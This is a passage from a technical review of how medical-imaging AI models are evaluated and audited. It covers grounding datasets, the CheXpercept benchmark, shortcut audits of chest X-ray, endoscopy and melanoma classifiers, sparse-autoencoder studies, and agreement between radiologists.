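All of these tests need clinicians' markings, which are slow to produce and vary in ways that affect the scores. A single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes in ChestX-ray14, and Qiu notes that the radiologist first saw a keyword that software had extracted from the report. A box drawn this way can show where a nodule is, but it isn't independent evidence that the nodule exists.

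*ReXGroundingCT* (2025) links sentences in radiology reports to outlines in 3,142 chest CT scans. GPT-4 extracted the positive lung and pleural findings from each report, expert annotators outlined them on the scan, and board-certified radiologists checked the quality. The dataset has 8,028 findings with 16,301 separately marked parts, because one sentence can describe several nodules. About 79% of the findings are focal (confined to a definite spot).

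In the training scans, annotators marked at most three examples of each finding. If a report mentions many nodules and a model marks a fourth, the dataset can't show whether the fourth is a mistake. Every instance is outlined in the validation and test scans, but *Decouple and Reason* (2026) reports only 50 validation scans and 100 test scans.

Scores on this dataset are low. *Instance-Guided Report Anchoring for Text-Free 3D Abnormality Segmentation in Chest CT* (2026) reports a Dice of 0.31 and a hit rate of 74%. It evaluates 200 validation scans, four times the official number, so its results may not be comparable with others. *Decouple and Reason* defines a hit as a Dice of at least 0.1, which two equally large regions reach by sharing a tenth of their volume. If the 74% uses the same definition, the region the model marks usually overlaps the finding at least slightly.

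*PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) provides chest X-ray reports in Spanish and English, with boxes marking the findings. Centaur Labs, whose platform the annotators used, counts 4,555 studies, 3,099 of them abnormal. The reports contain 7,037 sentences that describe a finding and 3,422 that rule one out. PYCAD reports that fourteen radiologists at a hospital in Alicante discarded unsuitable studies and drew the boxes.

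*PadChest-GR* provides up to two sets of boxes for each positive sentence, drawn independently by different readers, and this is its most useful feature for checking explanations. Researchers can measure how much two radiologists' boxes overlap for the same sentence and compare a model's overlap with that figure. If two readers' boxes for a hazy opacity have an IoU of only 0.5, a model that reaches 0.45 is doing about as well as the task allows.

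### CheXpercept's four stages

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *CheXpercept*, test how much a model perceives of a finding it has correctly named. Their benchmark has 10,400 questions on 2,100 chest X-rays and covers seven findings and diagnoses, including effusion, consolidation and an enlarged heart. It goes through up to four stages:

1. Is the lesion present?
2. Does the outline drawn on the image need major revision?
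3. At which coloured points should the outline expand or contract, and which of four new outlines is the result?
4. How is the lesion distributed, where is it, how severe is it, and which side is worse?

A segmentation model drew the outlines, and six medical experts kept only those that traced the lesion precisely. This excluded lesions that the model outlined badly, so the benchmark probably over-represents clearer cases. Software then distorted some of the remaining outlines to create the wrong ones for stages 2 and 3.

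The table shows accuracy when the benchmark replaces each wrong answer with the right one before the next stage, so that early mistakes don't affect later answers.

| Model | Present? | Outline right? | Fix the outline | Describe the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 90.0% | 57.1% | 10.9% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.3% | 54.7% | 8.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | 88.5% | 55.3% | 2.0% | 28.7% |
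| Qwen3.6-27B | 92.2% | 50.6% | 2.9% | 16.0% |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 91.4% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 76.8% | 50.9% | 0.1% | 4.0% |

Two-thirds of the X-rays show the lesion, so a model that always answered "yes" would get 66.7% at the first stage. MedGemma1.5-4B scored 66.8%, and it reported a lesion on essentially every X-ray without one. At the second stage, guessing would get 50%, and the best of the 14 models reached 57.1%. So a model can be right nine times in ten that an effusion is present and still barely tell a good outline of it from a bad one.

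The last two columns understate how well the models did, because a model passes a stage only if it answers every part correctly. Gemini-3.1-pro got the four descriptions right 75%, 57%, 80% and 88% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right in about 30% of cases, close to the 35% it achieved. The main results also don't include radiologists' scores on the same questions. The second stage is the strongest evidence, since it is a single yes-or-no question on which nearly every model scored close to chance.

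The five medical models were no better than the open general-purpose models at judging outlines, and were worse at describing lesions. Choi and colleagues attribute this to training that favours medical text over images.

### Patches and examples a clinician can reject

Some models build the location into the score. They divide the image into patches and compare each patch with a prototype, a stored example of what the model is looking for. In a common form, the score for finding m is

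a_m = max_p sim(z_p, v_m),

where z_p holds the features of patch p, v_m is the prototype and sim measures their similarity. The model can then show the winning patch beside the training image that supplied the prototype.

Qiu describes CIPL, one such method for chest X-rays. During training, it repeatedly replaces each prototype with the most similar patch from a training image that has the same label, so every prototype is a piece of a real patient's X-ray. But the label applies to the whole image, so if many patients with effusions have a drainage tube, a patch showing the tube could become the prototype for "effusion".

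A clinician can catch a finding scored from the wrong place by looking at the image patch behind the score. Suppose a model scores "spiculated margin" at 0.9 because a patch on the edge of a rib resembles its prototype, while the patch on the nodule scores only 0.4. The radiologist rejects the rib patch, the software takes the next-best one, and the score falls to 0.4 before the diagnosis predictor runs again. If the nodule is in fact spiculated, the radiologist rejects the patch but still confirms the finding. In that case, the radiologist could not have spotted the error from the finding scores alone, because the 0.9 was correct.

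Rejecting the prototype itself has wider effects. If the stored example shows a rib, the developer has to replace it, which changes the model for every patient.

A patch is also less precise than it looks. The class maps in Qiu's experiments have a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers about 2% of the X-ray, often far more than a small nodule does. In a deep network, a cell's features also depend on the area around it, so the evidence may lie outside the cell.

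*RadPRISM* (2026) pairs each concept with an attention map and matching passages from earlier radiology reports. Radiologists rated the map, the yes-or-no prediction and the passages separately on 100 X-rays from each of two test sets, so they could accept a finding and reject the evidence for it. But only one radiologist saw each case, so the study can't measure how often two radiologists would reject the same map.

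In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from 1 to 5. They gave 54.3% a 4 or 5 and 26.7% a 1. The 1s went mostly to heatmaps that highlighted pacemaker leads and other devices. In a separate check of 100 cases, the model's urgency ratings hardly agreed with a radiologist's (weighted kappa 0.14), so a good heatmap did not mean a good decision.

### The right place and the wrong property

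A washout map that fills the 15 mm liver lesion exactly may still reflect low density or arterial hyperenhancement, because both occupy the same place as washout. Location can separate findings only when they occupy different places, as with a capsule, which forms a rim around the lesion. To separate findings that share a location, researchers have to change one property while keeping the location fixed, as part of an audit of what the model relies on.

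A heatmap that locates disease better can even be a worse guide to what the classifier used. Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies a classifier's heatmap by a second map, which shows how unusual each patch is compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a network trained without disease labels. In a comparison matched for area, PACE overlapped better with radiologists' boxes at strict thresholds. But when Qiu covered parts of the image to find which ones affected the classifier's output, PACE matched those parts less well than the two standard methods did.

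Diffuse findings have no precise location to check against. About 21% of the findings in ReXGroundingCT are non-focal, and *State-of-the-Art Text-Prompted Medical Segmentation Models Struggle to Ground Chest CT Findings* (2025) reports that models have particular trouble locating these. Experts in the triage study nevertheless gave their highest average grade, 4.33, to heatmaps for oedema, which often spreads through both lungs. When disease is nearly everywhere in the lungs, a high grade reveals little about the model, because a hotspot almost anywhere in them can look well placed.

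A finding that the model marks as absent has no location to check. If the model misses washout in a liver lesion, for example, it highlights no image patch for the radiologist to reject.

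## Audits of what trained models rely on

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on later X-rays. A classifier can therefore find many collapsed lungs by recognising the tube, but patients without drains most need the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a standard network had an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without.

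An audit examines a trained model to find out which image properties its predictions depend on. Since most models don't produce scores for clinical findings, an auditor first picks something measurable in the model, such as a direction in its internal values, and then gives it a name clinicians would recognise. Finally, the auditor checks whether predictions change when the named property changes, though many audits omit this step.

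### A CT audit with 376,194 phrases

The largest audit of this kind covers 221 diagnoses and dates from August 2026. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) trained an image network and a text network together on CT scans and reports from 38,317 patients, so that a scan and its report would have similar numerical representations. They then used a language model to split the findings sections of the reports into short observations. After they removed exact duplicates, 376,194 observations remained, including many near-duplicates and observations that rule a finding out.

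Each phrase has two representations. One comes from the trained text network and can be compared with a scan. The other comes from a general language model and is a direction in a space of 5,120 dimensions, where phrases with similar meanings lie close together. The system describes a scan x as

h(x) = Σ_j s_j(x) e_j, rescaled to length one,

where s_j(x) is the similarity between the scan and phrase j, and e_j is the direction of phrase j. A scan that resembles many phrases about effusions therefore gets a description that points towards effusions.

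Wu and colleagues then fitted a linear probe for each diagnosis to these descriptions. They took the diagnoses from billing-style codes in the health record for the hospital visit when the patient had a CT scan of the lung arteries. On 2,612 test scans, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.662 for probes on an earlier CT model.

To find out what a probe had learned, they calculated

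a_qj = w_q · ẽ_j,

where w_q holds the probe's weights for diagnosis q, and ẽ_j is the direction of phrase j after subtracting the average of all phrases and rescaling to length one. A high value means that the probe points in nearly the same direction as the phrase. They averaged the values over 20 fits of each probe and ranked all 376,194 phrases for every diagnosis.

Only 97 different phrases account for the 221 first-place rankings. One phrase, about calcified atherosclerosis in the aorta and coronary arteries, ranks first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection, chronic pain and major depressive disorder. Another, about widened bile ducts, ranks first for 15. The table shows the four groups of phrases that Wu and colleagues single out, with the explanations they consider likely.

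| Leading phrases | Examples of diagnoses | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Calcified aorta or coronary arteries | Osteoporosis, depression, chronic bronchitis | Age and vascular disease |
| Fluid or consolidation in the air spaces of the lungs | High blood sodium, abnormal glucose | Acute illness |
| Widened bile ducts | Dependence on a ventilator or oxygen, encephalopathy | Earlier procedures or care |
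| Drains, stents and earlier surgery | Secondary cancer, failure to thrive | Earlier treatment |

Any one of these pairings might have a medical explanation. For example, older people have more calcified arteries and more osteoporosis. But a phrase that ranks first for both a bone disease and a urinary infection can't be specific evidence of either.

The more accurate probes had the same problem. Phrases about calcified vessels made up most of the top 25 for 44% of all probes, and for 37% of those with an AUROC of at least 0.75. But for bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways), pneumonia, coronary atherosclerosis and collapsed lung tissue, all of the top ten phrases described the disease or something closely related to it.

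Wu and colleagues clearly state the main limit of their score, which is that it describes the probe as a whole and not the evidence in one patient. Suppose, for example, that the osteoporosis probe has an alignment of 0.8 with calcified arteries and 0.5 with a vertebral fracture, so calcification ranks first. One patient's scan has a similarity of 0.1 to the calcification phrase and 0.6 to the fracture phrase. Ignoring the rescaling, calcification adds 0.08 to this patient's score and the fracture adds 0.30. Calcification still ranks first, and would do so even if the patient had none.

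### Limiting the probes to clinical evidence

Wu and colleagues next tried to make the probes use better evidence. Clinicians wrote rules to select phrases that name direct or associated signs of each diagnosis, and to exclude phrases that name drains, stents and other devices. For 135 of the 221 diagnoses, no phrase in the bank qualified. For the other 86, the team rebuilt the scan descriptions from the selected phrases alone and fitted new probes.

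The mean AUROC was 0.751 with the selected phrases and 0.741 with the full bank. AUROC was higher with the selected phrases for 55 diagnoses and lower for 31. Half of the restricted banks had 1,744 phrases or fewer, less than 0.5% of the full bank. The phrases with the most weight also made more clinical sense in the examples shown. They described pleural effusions for congestive heart failure and a flattened main vein for low blood volume.

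Accuracy therefore doesn't require phrases about unrelated conditions, but the new probes may still use unrelated information. Every similarity s_j(x) is computed from the same 768 numbers, the image network's summary of the scan. A bank of 1,744 phrases could in principle preserve all 768, just as enough random words can preserve everything in a CLIP representation. A probe could then pick up a patient's age from small differences between the scan's similarities to phrases about effusions.

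In practice, phrases selected for one diagnosis resemble each other, so some of the other information is probably lost or hard to use. The restriction is tightest for low blood volume, where 56 phrases can preserve at most 56 independent numbers. The AUROC for that diagnosis was 0.730, compared with 0.708 with the full bank. Repeating the experiment with equally large banks of random phrases would show how much the clinicians' choice of phrases matters. Wu and colleagues conclude that they have not shown that any patient's prediction used a confounder (a misleading property that happens to occur with the diagnosis), or that the restriction removed one.

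### Pasting instruments into endoscopy images

Two audits of the same model can also disagree. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) studied a network that classifies endoscopy images of the gut as normal or abnormal. They asked whether it responded to polyps, as it should, and to instruments in the picture, which indicate neither health nor disease.

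They first used Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors, fitting 20 directions for each concept from different sets of 45 images. All 20 polyp directions raised the "abnormal" score on the abnormal test images, as expected. The instrument directions had no statistically significant effect.

The second method, concept relevance propagation, works backwards from a prediction to calculate how much each of the 2,048 channels (maps) in the studied layer contributed to it. On normal images, channels that responded to instruments contributed to the prediction "normal".

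To settle the question, Storås and colleagues cut insertion tubes out of some images and pasted them into images without instruments. Accuracy fell from 0.943 to 0.783 on abnormal images and rose from 0.949 to 0.967 on normal ones. Adding the tube caused the network to classify about 16 more of every 100 abnormal images as normal. The first method had not detected this shortcut, which could cause disease to be missed.

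Accuracy may have fallen partly because a pasted tube can cover a polyp. Pasting in healthy tissue of the same shape instead would show how much of the fall this explains. The higher accuracy on normal images suggests that the model also responds to the tube itself, since covering healthy tissue shouldn't make it look healthier.

Storås and colleagues think the first method failed because a linear classifier can give a skewed estimate of a concept's direction. The researchers also found that instruments marked with the number 20 were associated with "abnormal", which suggests another explanation: different instruments may push the prediction in opposite directions, and a single direction for "instrument" would average out their effects. The second method works only if single channels represent the concept, and for bright white instruments, the most relevant channels did not represent instruments.

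### Generated images and two dermatologists

An instrument has edges and can be cut out, but the pigment pattern of a mole can't. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used generated images instead. They audited five classifiers that try to tell melanoma from harmless lookalikes, two of them smartphone apps. The audit had four steps:

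1. For each classifier, train a generator that turns a photograph into two similar versions, one that the classifier scores as benign and one that it scores as malignant. Training discourages any change that doesn't move the classifier's score in the intended direction.
2. Discard pairs with visible flaws and pairs that don't get the intended scores.
3. Show the remaining pairs in random order to two dermatologists, who don't know which version is which. Each independently records which one looks more like melanoma and what differs between them.
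4. Count how often each difference occurs, and whether it is more common in the malignant or the benign versions.

Over thousands of images, lesion darkness was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers. Darker lesions usually counted towards melanoma, as they do for dermatologists. The exception was ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin scope), which were absent from its training. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks and to the number of colours in the lesion.

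The dermatologists also noted many differences outside the lesion, such as hair, brown spots, skin texture and how pink the skin was. On ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently made a melanoma prediction more likely. This effect was strongest in a classifier trained only on images of light skin, which could mean more false alarms for patients with dark skin. One of the apps, Scanoma, labelled a harmless lesion malignant partly because the skin around it lacked visible grooves. No list of melanoma findings would include skin grooves, so an audit limited to such a list would have missed this.

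These counts don't measure how strongly a property affects a classifier. A difference can have a low count because few photographs have the property, or because dermatologists overlook it. The generator can also change several properties of an image at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of colour separately by shifting the colour of all 20,260 images in one collection and recomputing the scores. Pinker images received more benign scores from one classifier, by up to 0.17, and more malignant scores from Scanoma. Both results matched what the dermatologists had recorded. In *More than skin deep* (2024), a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave explains that pinkness can come from lighting or colour balance. Two photographs of the same mole could therefore get different scores because of the lighting.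 The evidence for the other properties is weaker because no available technique could reliably change one of them, such as the pigment network, without changing anything else.

### Sparse autoencoders in medical models

These audits all test properties that someone can already name or see. Sparse autoencoders, which Hill and colleagues used to split concepts, search a model's internal values for features without being given a list. They are useful because single neurons are hard to interpret. Khosravi explains in *Beyond Explainability* that one neuron in a chest X-ray model might respond to both pneumothorax and pleural effusion. The autoencoder is meant to separate such mixtures into features that each have one meaning.

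*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of how often features can be described accurately, because it scored almost every feature instead of a selection. The researchers extracted 16,384 features from MAIRA-2, which writes chest X-ray reports. A language model described each feature from 50 examples, and the researchers tested whether the description predicted when the feature would be active in up to 200 new examples. Only 288 descriptions (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level of guessing. The high-scoring descriptions covered chest tubes and calcified aortas, but also writing habits, such as using "however" before a possible problem. The language model that wrote the descriptions received only text, so it may have missed features that depend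 on the image.

Bouzid and colleagues then tested what the features do by adding a feature's direction to MAIRA-2's internal values while it wrote a report. If the feature for pleural effusion works as named, the new report should gain an effusion and otherwise stay the same. A second language model compared reports written with and without the change for 7,906 X-ray studies. Unrelated changes were more common than intended ones. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way. Across all features, about 35% of reports didn't change. In one report, strengthening a feature described as "immediate notification of findings by telephone" added a pneumothorax and a second effusion. A description can therefore predict when a feature is active without describing its effect on the report.

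Another way to test features is to switch them off. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) does this with Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their reports. Keeping as few as ten top features often nearly restored the original AUROC for masses or suspicious calcifications, and switching off more than ten made it drop sharply. The classifier evidently depends on this small group of features, but not all of them are about the finding. One is active in the background whether or not there are calcifications. Nakka takes this as a sign that the model partly relies on the background, but a feature that is active in both cases may do little to tell them apart. Finding out whether it matters would require switching off that feature by itself.

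The features' locations are also less convincing when measured. In the example heatmaps for calcifications, seven of the top ten features were strongly active inside the marked region. Nakka also scored each feature's boxes from 0 to 1, counting a box as correct if its overlap (IoU) with the marked region was at least 0.25. These ten features scored between 0.005 and 0.278.

In CT and MRI, the results so far mostly concern anatomy. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 image slices and two foundation models. They report that ten features recover 87.8% of one model's performance at recognising anatomy, which is an AUROC of about 0.80 compared with the model's 0.907. Guessing gives 0.5, so the ten features recover about 73% of the model's advantage over guessing.

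Given five descriptions to choose from, a language model picked the right one for 83 of 100 selected features from one model and 70 of 100 from the other. The descriptions covered the type of scan, the viewing plane, the body part and the patient's demographics. The dataset contained no disease cases, and no clinician checked the descriptions, so it is unknown whether the method would find a feature such as washout.

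Two other studies of CT models do concern clinical findings. *MedConcept* (2026) matches each feature to the most similar entry in a dictionary of medical terms, so every feature gets a name whether or not the name fits. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) uses no autoencoder and reports that about ten channels are enough to detect a given finding. Setting those channels to zero lowers the AUROC of that finding's probe about 20 times as much as it lowers the AUROC of the probes for other findings. This effect is far more selective than that of the changes to MAIRA-2, but it was measured on probes that the researchers fitted themselves. It therefore shows where the model stores information about a finding, not whether a diagnosis depends on that information.

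### Alignment, correlation and effect

The methods differ in how much they can prove, and the name an audit gives a property doesn't show which kind of evidence supports it.

| What researchers do | What they can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a probe's direction with phrases | The probe points towards a phrase | Whether the property affects any patient's prediction |
| Compare accuracy between groups of patients | Accuracy varies with the property | Whether another difference between the groups is the cause |
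| Change the model's internal values | The output depends on those values | Whether their name is right |
| Change the image | The output depends on the change | Whether the edit changed anything else |

If a probe can read a property from a model's internal values, that is weak evidence even that the model learned the property in training. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) shows that a probe on an untrained network's internal values can tell which hospital or scanner produced a brain MRI. An untrained network is therefore a useful control. Wesp and colleagues included one, and its features reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65 for anatomy, so most of what their trained models encode comes from training.

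Comparisons between groups are more informative when the groups are otherwise alike. The drain comparison falls short of this because patients with drains may also have larger lung collapses, which are easier to see. Wu and colleagues cite a better-controlled example, in which Badgeley and colleagues tested a hip-fracture classifier on patients matched on personal characteristics and on how the hospital had handled them. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52, which is close to chance, so nearly all of its apparent skill had come from differences in those factors.

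Changing the image is the only one of these methods that tests a visible property directly, and it works for a single patient. For example, a researcher could brighten the 15 mm liver lesion to match the surrounding liver on the later scan only. This would remove the washout without changing the lesion's size, position, capsule or arterial hyperenhancement. As a control, the researcher could make an equally large change to a patch of healthy liver. If the probability of carcinoma fell only after the first edit, the model's diagnosis would depend on the washout. The researcher could then compare the model's response with LI-RADS, under which removing the washout would lower the lesion from LR-5 to LR-4.

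## How consistently clinicians name findings

A radiologist checks a model's washout score by deciding whether the lesion washes out, but another radiologist may decide differently. If the model's answers differ from one radiologist's no more often than a second radiologist's would, a difference is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Researchers measure how often clinicians disagree by having several of them read the same images independently.

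### Liver features

In *A Multicenter Assessment of Interreader Reliability of LI-RADS Version 2018* (Hong, Chernyak and Choi, 2023), 43 radiologists from nine countries read 484 CT and MRI exams, with two readers per exam. The readers scrolled through whole scans, as they would in practice, and 39 described themselves as experts in liver imaging. The study reports intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs), which estimate how much of the variation in readings comes from real differences between lesions. For a yes-or-no finding, an ICC is nearly the same as kappa.

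The ICC was 0.65 for arterial hyperenhancement, 0.53 for washout and 0.50 for the capsule, all below the kappas of 0.785 to 0.944 from the MRI study of 214 tumours. The original clinical reports recorded washout in 57% of the lesions. At that frequency, an ICC of 0.53 means two readers would disagree about washout in roughly 23 of every 100 lesions. They would disagree about the capsule in about 18, because capsules are rarer and the readers agree on many lesions without one.

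In one case, the clinical report described a 21 mm lesion with arterial hyperenhancement and washout, which made it LR-5. One study reader saw a target-like pattern and chose LR-M. The other saw no major features and chose LR-2, probably benign. Surgeons removed the lesion, and it was a hepatocellular carcinoma. A model that reported washout would have matched one of the three radiologists.

Agreement also depends on which images readers see. *Current State of Evidence for Use of MRI in LI‐RADS* describes a study by Fowler and colleagues. Its 113 readers assessed 380 sets of images and reached ICCs of 0.84 to 0.87 for the same three features. Hong and colleagues point out that these readers saw preselected images, which may have shown the features more clearly. A radiologist checking a model in a clinic has the whole scan, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to agreement in practice.

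### Breast, lung and skin findings

Zarcaro, Santonocito and colleagues (2024) asked three radiologists to describe 462 lesions on contrast-enhanced mammograms (*Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon*). Their agreement (kappa) was 0.820 for recognising calcifications, 0.566 for the margin of a mass and 0.523 for its shape. It was lower for the distribution of enhancement that didn't form a mass (0.387) and for the final BI-RADS category (0.364).

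Zarcaro and colleagues found similar sensitivity for all three readers, at 88% to 91%, but specificity ranged from 52% to 80%. At those rates, one reader would have flagged about 60 of the study's 302 benign lesions as suspicious and another about 145. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the low agreement did not affect diagnostic performance.

Studies with two readers often report higher values. In *Diagnostic Utility of Automated Breast Volume Scan*, an ultrasound study, kappa ranged from 0.715 to 0.952 for the descriptors and was 0.828 for the category. Such figures need checking, however. For example, *Comparison of medical image interpretation time between conventional and automated methods* reports an agreement of 0.83 for lesion orientation, but one reader called all 24 lesions parallel and the other called 23 parallel. They agreed on 23 lesions, which is the number expected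 by chance, so kappa is 0.

Kalsi, Linton-Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic CT features and differentiation model*, tested nine radiologists on 30 lung lesions in people who had already had cancer. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 for cavitation (a hollow inside the lesion), 0.51 for spiculation, 0.27 for lobulation and 0.22 for a feeding blood vessel. Three radiologists in *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator* (2026) agreed far better on small solid nodules, with a kappa of 0.770 even for lobulation. A developer who cites only one of these studies could therefore misrepresent how consistently radiologists identify lobulation.

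Agreement among dermatologists spans a similar range. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), kappas on 200 images ranged from 0.05 for structureless brown areas to 0.55 for shiny white streaks. The blue-white veil, a well-known sign of melanoma, had a kappa of 0.35. *Expert agreement on the presence and spatial localization of melanocytic features* (Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues) reports an agreement of 0.76 for the veil and 0.89 for the streaks, but its images were chosen as good examples of each feature, which most patients' moles are not.

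### Are simpler findings more reliable?

The studies that measured agreement on both elemental findings and overall assessments in the same readers don't support a general rule that clinicians agree on the findings and disagree only about the overall assessment. The table includes a pooled analysis of 15 liver MRI studies by Kang and colleagues, which the LI-RADS review also describes, and an ultrasound study of salivary gland tumours, *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound* (2026). The liver figures are ICCs, except for the pooled kappas, and the others are kappas.

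| Study | Readers | Findings | Final category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, Hong and colleagues | 43, two per exam | 0.50–0.65 | 0.58 (LR-5 or not) |
| Liver, Fowler and colleagues | 113 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.67 (CT), 0.73 (MRI) |
| Liver MRI, Kang and colleagues | 15 studies | 0.66–0.72 | 0.70 |
| Breast, Zarcaro and colleagues | 3 | 0.25–0.66 | 0.36 |
| Lung, Kalsi and colleagues | 9 | 0.22–0.89 | 0.44 |
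| Salivary gland | 6 | 0.27–0.77 | 0.48 (benign or malignant) |

In the breast study, readers agreed more on nine of the ten lesion features than on the category, but in the lung study, radiologists agreed less on five of the eight features than on their overall classification. The comparison also depends on the scale. Hong and colleagues report an ICC of 0.68 for a four-level version of LI-RADS, which is higher than for any of the three features. But that version puts LR-5 and LR-M on the same level, so two readers who disagree about whether a cancer is hepatocellular would count as agreeing.

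The composition rule affects how often disagreements about findings change the diagnosis. Suppose that whenever one radiologist sees a finding, a second also sees it 90% of the time, independently for each finding. If the diagnosis requires all four findings, as in Hou and colleagues' model, the second radiologist will confirm only 66% of the first one's carcinomas (0.9⁴). Under LI-RADS, a 15 mm lesion needs only arterial hyperenhancement and washout to be LR-5, so the second radiologist will confirm 81%. A 25 mm lesion with all three features needs hyperenhancement and just one of the other two, which raises the figure to 89%.

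Agreement depends more consistently on how fine the distinction is. In the breast study, kappa was 0.791 for the absence of enhancement, 0.664 for its type, 0.566 for the margin of an enhancing mass and 0.470 for calling that margin irregular. The dermatologists had a kappa of 0.49 for whether a mole's structure was asymmetrical, but 0.36 when they also had to count the axes of asymmetry. This favours models with a hierarchy of kind. Dermatologists already have such a hierarchy, and *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* describes it as a consensus list of 31 specific features in nine broader groups. If a model scored both levels, a clinician could confirm the broad feature even when the specific one was disputed.

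A finding can help with diagnosis even when clinicians often disagree about whether it is present. Kappa for emphysema was only 0.38 in the lung study, yet radiologists recorded it in 69% of patients with a new lung cancer and 27% of those with a metastasis. Kalsi and colleagues combined emphysema with three other findings in a formula that separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81, measured on the same scans they used to fit it. Disagreements partly average out across hundreds of patients, but a clinician who rejects the model's "emphysema" in a single patient may just be reading the scan differently.

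Low agreement among clinicians also changes what counts as a good score for a model. The lung-nodule model of Ali and colleagues agreed with radiologists' graded ratings at weighted kappas of 0.19 to 0.57. Much of that range, though low, overlaps with the nine radiologists' agreement with one another. Only a comparison on the same nodules and scale could show how much of the shortfall is due to the model.

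### Different reports of the same image

Radiologists may describe the same finding differently. One may write "pulmonary nodule in the right upper lobe anterior segment" and another "right lung pulmonary nodule". One may give a heart-to-chest ratio of 0.55 where another writes "mild cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). These differences matter because researchers often grade a model by comparing its text with a single radiologist's report.

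In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a report-writing model's grade depends on how the reference report is written. They used a language model to rewrite chest X-ray reports in up to 12 ways, for example with less anatomical detail or without most of the normal findings. Thirteen radiologists reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and judged that 98.8% had no difference that would change the patient's care. Jeong and colleagues then graded nine report-writing models against both versions of reports from four datasets.

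On one dataset, the models Libra and CheXOne ranked first and third under RadCliQ, a widely used score, and Libra was clearly better than CheXOne. When the reference reports were rewritten to condense the normal findings, CheXOne rose to first and Libra fell to second. Across all 12 rewrites of the reports, Libra did significantly worse than CheXOne in six, tied in four and did better in two.

Vocabulary is part of the explanation. On another dataset, the model MedVersa used the combined term "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports, and MedGemma-4B used it in 0.7%. When the reference reports also described the heart and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) together, MedVersa's score rose by 0.07 and MedGemma's fell by 0.13. On a different measure, GREEN, one model's report scored 0.833 out of 1 against one reference and 0 against an equivalent reference that summarised the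 normal findings.

Some measures shifted much less, and CRIMSON, which ignores normal findings, shifted least overall. A language model produced the variation, so the study shows how such differences in style would affect a score, but not how often two radiologists differ in these ways. The results are still a good reason to grade a model against several equivalent reports and publish the spread of scores.

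### Findings that the report leaves out

Radiologists routinely leave out normal findings, and sometimes abnormal ones that wouldn't affect treatment. If a report doesn't mention washout, the radiologist may have looked and seen none, seen it and thought it unimportant, or never considered it. Hou and colleagues' liver reports mention only about 1.2 of the catalogue's 40 findings per lesion.

Suppose 60 of 100 lesions have washout, the reports mention it in 30, and a program labels the other 70 "absent". Thirty of those labels are wrong. A model that read washout perfectly would appear to have 30 false positives and a specificity of 57% instead of 100%. Training on these labels would teach a model to predict what radiologists write down rather than what is on the scan.

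The omissions probably also depend on the suspected diagnosis. A radiologist who suspects hepatocellular carcinoma has a reason to mention faint washout, because it supports the diagnosis, but may not report it in a lesion that looks benign. The washout labels then carry information about the diagnosis, which is another source of leakage.

Treating unmentioned findings as unknown avoids false negatives in the labels, but leaves few examples of absence. If nearly every remaining washout label is "present", a model can score well by always reporting washout. Explicit statements such as "no pleural effusion" provide some examples of absence, and a program can infer others from more general statements. For instance, "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality" makes a new pneumothorax unlikely, but doesn't rule out an old rib fracture. For a test set, it is safer for clinicians to look at each image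 and answer "present", "absent" or "can't tell" for every finding in the vocabulary.

### Panels, votes and recorded doubt

A majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the readers share, and the majority label alone doesn't show how close the vote was.

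In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists examined 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on the diagnosis for 424 lesions, and at least five agreed for 720. A dataset that kept only the majority diagnosis would therefore not distinguish 296 disputed lesions from the unanimous ones, and would have no label for another 72. All eight agreed on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue.

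Researchers have combined the ratings in LIDC, a public collection of lung CT scans, in several ways, and each discards something different:

- *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026) takes a majority vote and counts any spiculation rating from 2 to 5 as "present". Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 therefore become "present", while 1, 1 and 5 become "absent", even though one reader saw marked spiculation.
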